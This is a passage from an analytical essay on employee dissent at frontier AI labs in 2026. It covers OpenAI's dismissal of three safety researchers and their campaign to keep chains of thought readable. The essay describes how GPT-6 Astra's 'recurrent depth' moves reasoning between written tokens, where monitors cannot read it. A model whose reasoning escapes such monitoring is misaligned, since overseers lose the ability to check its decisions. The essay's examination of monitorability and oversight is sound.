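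Suppose instead that she tells a regulator that Google's monitoring failed for a month, during which someone used the model to work on a pathogen. She would reveal far more confidential information, but the law would be much more likely to protect her. Whistleblower laws can therefore help outsiders learn about particular failures. They do little for the general debate about open and closed models, in which employees mostly offer judgments based on many small observations.

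A pending case may show how far British law protects employees who speak out. A former AI engineer is suing Google for unfair dismissal after he handed out flyers at DeepMind's London offices about its work for the Israeli government, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He argues that leafleting and emailing his colleagues was whistleblowing. A tribunal may have to decide whether the flyers gave information or only expressed a view. He also claims that Google discriminated against his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, which could help him even if the flyers don't count as whistleblowing. Google disputes his account and concluded that he had resigned, which he denies.

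### The companies' case for confidentiality

Trade secrets and unfixed security holes are good reasons for confidentiality agreements and for reviewing research papers. Investors wouldn't pay for research that any departing engineer could give away. Google defended its British non-compete terms by citing the confidential nature of its work.

Confidentiality also makes it easier for colleagues to trust each other. A researcher who suspects that her team's safety test is flawed should be able to say so in a message without worrying that someone will post it on X. If people stop writing such concerns down, the company gets worse at finding its own mistakes, and outside investigators later have fewer records to examine.

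Spider's Web points out that employees may also misjudge a risk, lack the wider context or disagree with a lawful decision. The company may then be unable to defend itself in public without revealing private facts about a customer or colleague.

These are strong arguments for confidentiality agreements, but they don't justify a lifelong ban on criticism. A company can sue someone who publishes its training methods whether or not she has also promised not to criticise it. Non-disparagement agreements are easiest to defend when they help settle a dispute, since the employee and the company may both prefer to end it by promising not to attack each other. Such an agreement is fair if the employee gets something new in return and stays free to report dangers. OpenAI instead asked people to give up their right to criticise it to keep equity they had already earned.

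A confidentiality exception for reports of danger would address most security concerns if the reports went to a regulator. US law already lets workers disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Confidential facts in public warnings are harder to allow, because nobody can retract them if the employee has misjudged how an attacker could use them.

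Even a reasonable confidentiality agreement can put critics at risk, because it gives the company a legitimate reason to dismiss someone it may also want to remove for other reasons. Platformer reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, lost his job in April 2024 for leaking. He has said that the leak was just a safety document he shared with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier annoyed the company's leaders by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI has not published the document or the warning, and outsiders would need to see both to judge which one led to his dismissal.

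## Public dissent in 2026 and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees voiced a great deal of criticism in 2026 despite bans on it. In July, employees of the leading AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that she had signed it with 1,385 others. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that she guessed this was 8% to 10% of all staff at the frontier laboratories.

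If she was right, about nine in ten employees didn't sign. Some of them presumably disagreed or never saw the petition, and others may have been afraid to sign, so we can't tell from the count how common the view is. Signing was one of the safer ways to dissent, because a company can't easily punish hundreds of people for signing the same petition.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. He warned that the leading laboratories, including his earlier employer, OpenAI, were "gaming with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. They arguably risked more than he did, since Anthropic could still dismiss them.

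Staff at OpenAI were just as blunt. On 10 September Mikita Balesni wrote on X that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

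### Why some researchers can speak freely

Axios reporter Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes this freedom to the very small number of people who can do the most advanced research. Competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some also get favourable vesting schedules, and most can post fairly freely on X. One OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

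This explanation gives little reason to expect the same freedom for other staff. A contractor who rates a model's answers is easier to replace and usually owns no shares, and the company can let the contract run out. In the United States, a foreign worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Either worker might notice a badly run safety test. If scarcity protects people, employees who are easy to replace should be underrepresented among the petition's signatories. The organisers could check this if they know the signatories' jobs.

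Fame probably helps too, because the public will ask questions when a well-known researcher loses a job.

Asking for a slowdown also became easier in September. After Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research. An engineer who called for a slowdown in October was agreeing with her chief executive, at least in principle, so the many such statements since then are weaker evidence of how free employees are to disagree.

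### What the dissent changed

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also told Axios that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

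An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but ultimately bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. Sources close to the companies said that executives had also come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour.

All of these could have contributed. OpenAI's explanation fits the state bills better than the donation, because a more capable model isn't an obvious reason to stop funding a political group. Brockman may have been responding to his researchers or to bad publicity. Employees who say they changed OpenAI's policy may overstate their influence, but people who dislike that influence also describe it. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Axios that researchers had "neutered" the company. Curi also reports that researchers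 made it harder for Anthropic to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

### The dispute over readable reasoning

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had been campaigning to keep models' chains of thought readable by people. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and OpenAI and METR had used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this way to see how agents make decisions. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

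OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made model reasoning harder to follow. A conventional language model passes information through a series of layers, writes a token and then starts again. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model can use some layers twice before it writes a token. A model that uses its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, and need less memory. But more of its thinking happens between the written tokens, where people can't read it.

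OpenAI's own system card for Astra reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The critics worry more about later models, which might loop many more times and write down very little of their reasoning.

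### From the leak to the dismissals

According to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal during the summer for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

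Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that work. Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

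On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak, and its security staff questioned Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and told Balesni they suspected Greenblatt of the leak. On some of the phones, they found that the owner had turned on disappearing messages for chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

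OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had parted ways with three people, without naming them. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

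The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons in their meetings. By their accounts, it told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, Balesni that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. These differences make OpenAI's single public explanation harder to assess, but they don't prove that the reasons were false, because the three could have broken different rules.

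### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies. The letter was more conciliatory than their posts on X. They wrote that they were "immensely proud" to have been part of the team, and that until the week before, staff could disagree openly and draw on independent experts. They now worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do either.

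The researchers made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models. As long as safety depends on this ability, OpenAI and its competitors should not pursue developments that reduce it further.
- It should continue to support open dialogue between its researchers and outside safety groups, with clear rules for such contacts "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

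The fired safety researchers also denied being The Information's source. They wrote that their contacts with outsiders had taken place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI replied the next day in an unsigned note from its research leaders, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced in full. OpenAI wrote that its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It would not describe the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It also agreed that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including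 OpenAI.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would say it supported the letter's recommendations even if it didn't. Its later actions are better evidence. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators, so it did not abandon the partnerships, as the researchers had feared it would. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI's list of employees whom Apollo may talk to gives staff a clearer rule about outside contacts, but one that is more restrictive than the working culture the letter described.

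On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI had dismissed them for it. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an answer. Once Democrats control the House in January, its committees could subpoena the company for one.

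### Security breach or retaliation

Both sides agree that Korbak's job included talking to METR, that he and Balesni used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. They mostly dispute whether any of this broke OpenAI's rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals.

| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | The three mishandled it; OpenAI hasn't said what it was | They never shared any outside the company |
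| Contacts with outside groups | They went outside established procedures | The contacts were part of their work, and senior people knew about them |
| Signal | OpenAI hadn't approved its use, but this wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, says Korbak |
| The executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem | OpenAI had given Wang access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened the email by mistake and reported it within minutes |
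| The real reason | A breach of trust, not their safety concerns | Korbak and Balesni believe it was their safety work |

The denials are weak evidence. OpenAI would deny retaliating, and the researchers would deny leaking secrets, even if the accusations were true. Greenblatt also denies being The Information's source, but he too has a reputation to protect, and he now works for METR.

Records would be much more useful. If OpenAI did authorise Balesni to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, someone probably wrote that down. The file he sent would show whether he had removed the secrets. The written policy might also differ from everyday practice. The researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", which is not quite a claim that they followed every rule. Perhaps the policy was clear, nearly everyone ignored it, and OpenAI enforced it only against critics.

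How OpenAI treated the other employees whom security staff questioned could help show whether the dismissals were retaliation. Retaliation would look more likely if OpenAI kept employees who had also used disappearing messages with outsiders but had never campaigned for anything. It would look less likely if the company had treated uncritical employees just as harshly for the same conduct. The date when someone first proposed the dismissals would also help, since a proposal made before the leak would be hard to explain by anything the investigation found.

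Some evidence may be permanently lost because the researchers used disappearing messages. These protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, but they also delete the record of what was said. Whatever the researchers' reasons for using them, they may now be unable to show that their chats with Greenblatt were harmless, and OpenAI may be unable to show that they weren't.

A real breach and retaliation can also occur together. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him in 2024 that it would have given him only a warning for the alleged leak if he hadn't sent the board his memo about security, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. If he is right, the alleged leak gave OpenAI a reason to act and the memo made the punishment more severe. The same could be true of Korbak and Balesni. Mowshowitz suggests Aschenbrenner's case may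 also explain OpenAI's silence now, because the explicit reason it gave him made the company look worse.

Based on the public evidence, the September posts were probably not the main cause of the dismissals, because other employees had said similar things that month and nobody has reported a wider round of dismissals. Contact with outsiders is a more plausible cause, because OpenAI mentioned it to two of the three dismissed employees and included it as part of its public explanation. OpenAI may tolerate harsh opinions but punish staff who go too far in helping outsiders understand its models. It is unclear whether the company was enforcing reasonable secrecy or getting rid of people who pushed for more outside scrutiny.

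For the public, this is a serious limit on what staff can say. An employee who helps METR find the right logs gives outsiders something they can check, rather than one more opinion about whether OpenAI is reckless. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but even justified dismissals could have this effect if other staff don't know what the three did wrong.

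### Insiders as witnesses

Employees can correct mistakes that outsiders can't see. Greenblatt wrote in August that the AI agents reading logs for the Hugging Face investigation often missed key details, were wrong or sounded overconfident. Someone who had watched the tests could catch some of these errors in minutes.

They can also reveal that a company ignored a warning. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's account of the attack doesn't mention commercial pressure, so this exchange could change how we judge the company's mistakes. But the employees' story has passed through a newspaper and then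 through politicians who are critical of OpenAI. The original emails or notes, if there are any, would be much stronger evidence.

How reliable an insider is depends on what the claim is about. The two employees were in a good position to know what they had told executives, but they would be less reliable on why the executives refused, unless the executives told them why. Similarly, Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him for his safety work. He knows what he did and what OpenAI told him, but he didn't see the company's deliberations. Balesni's claim that AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone is a forecast, though his work may have given him better reasons for it than most people have.

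Korbak and Balesni's strong earlier views are another reason for caution. Before joining OpenAI, they already wanted companies to preserve readable reasoning, so we can't treat that opinion as something they learned from confidential information there. Their factual claim that Astra is harder to monitor is better supported, because it also appears in OpenAI's system card.

People can also gain from speaking out. Coxon's warning spread widely, and a dismissed researcher may find work more easily if the public sees them as a whistleblower rather than as careless with secrets. But both also lose something. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, which people rarely do only for attention. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, though his forecast could still be wrong.

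Many of the more than a thousand signatories read the same papers, work with each other and hear about the same incidents, so their signatures don't count as a thousand independent observations. If they share a mistaken assumption, another hundred names won't expose it. Agreement between people who saw different things, such as a security engineer who read the server logs and a researcher who trained the model, would be more convincing.

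### Little dissent over open weights

Almost none of this dissent was about whether models should be open or closed. The petition addressed the pace of development, Coxon objected to the race to build AI that improves itself, and the three OpenAI researchers wanted models whose reasoning people can read. None of them is known to have publicly demanded that their employer publish its model weights or stop publishing them. Employees who have commented on open weights, such as Yoav Artzi and Guillaume Princen, were not contradicting a decision by their own company.

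Staff may agree with their employers about open models, or care more about other dangers. Those who want AI to develop more slowly also have a reason not to campaign for open weights, because rivals can build on a model once it is public. Researchers willing to accuse their employers of endangering humanity were probably not too frightened to mention open models. The well-known ones, at least, seem to have stayed silent more because the subject was a low priority than because they were afraid.

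Their testimony still matters for the comparison because the case for closed models assumes that developers monitor them and act on what they find. The two employees reportedly warned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its own tests properly. The dispute over Astra also depended on secrecy about its design. If Astra had been an open-weight model, outsiders could have seen the loops without a leak, since anyone who runs a model needs to know how its layers connect. They would still have needed experiments to find out how much reasoning those loops hide.
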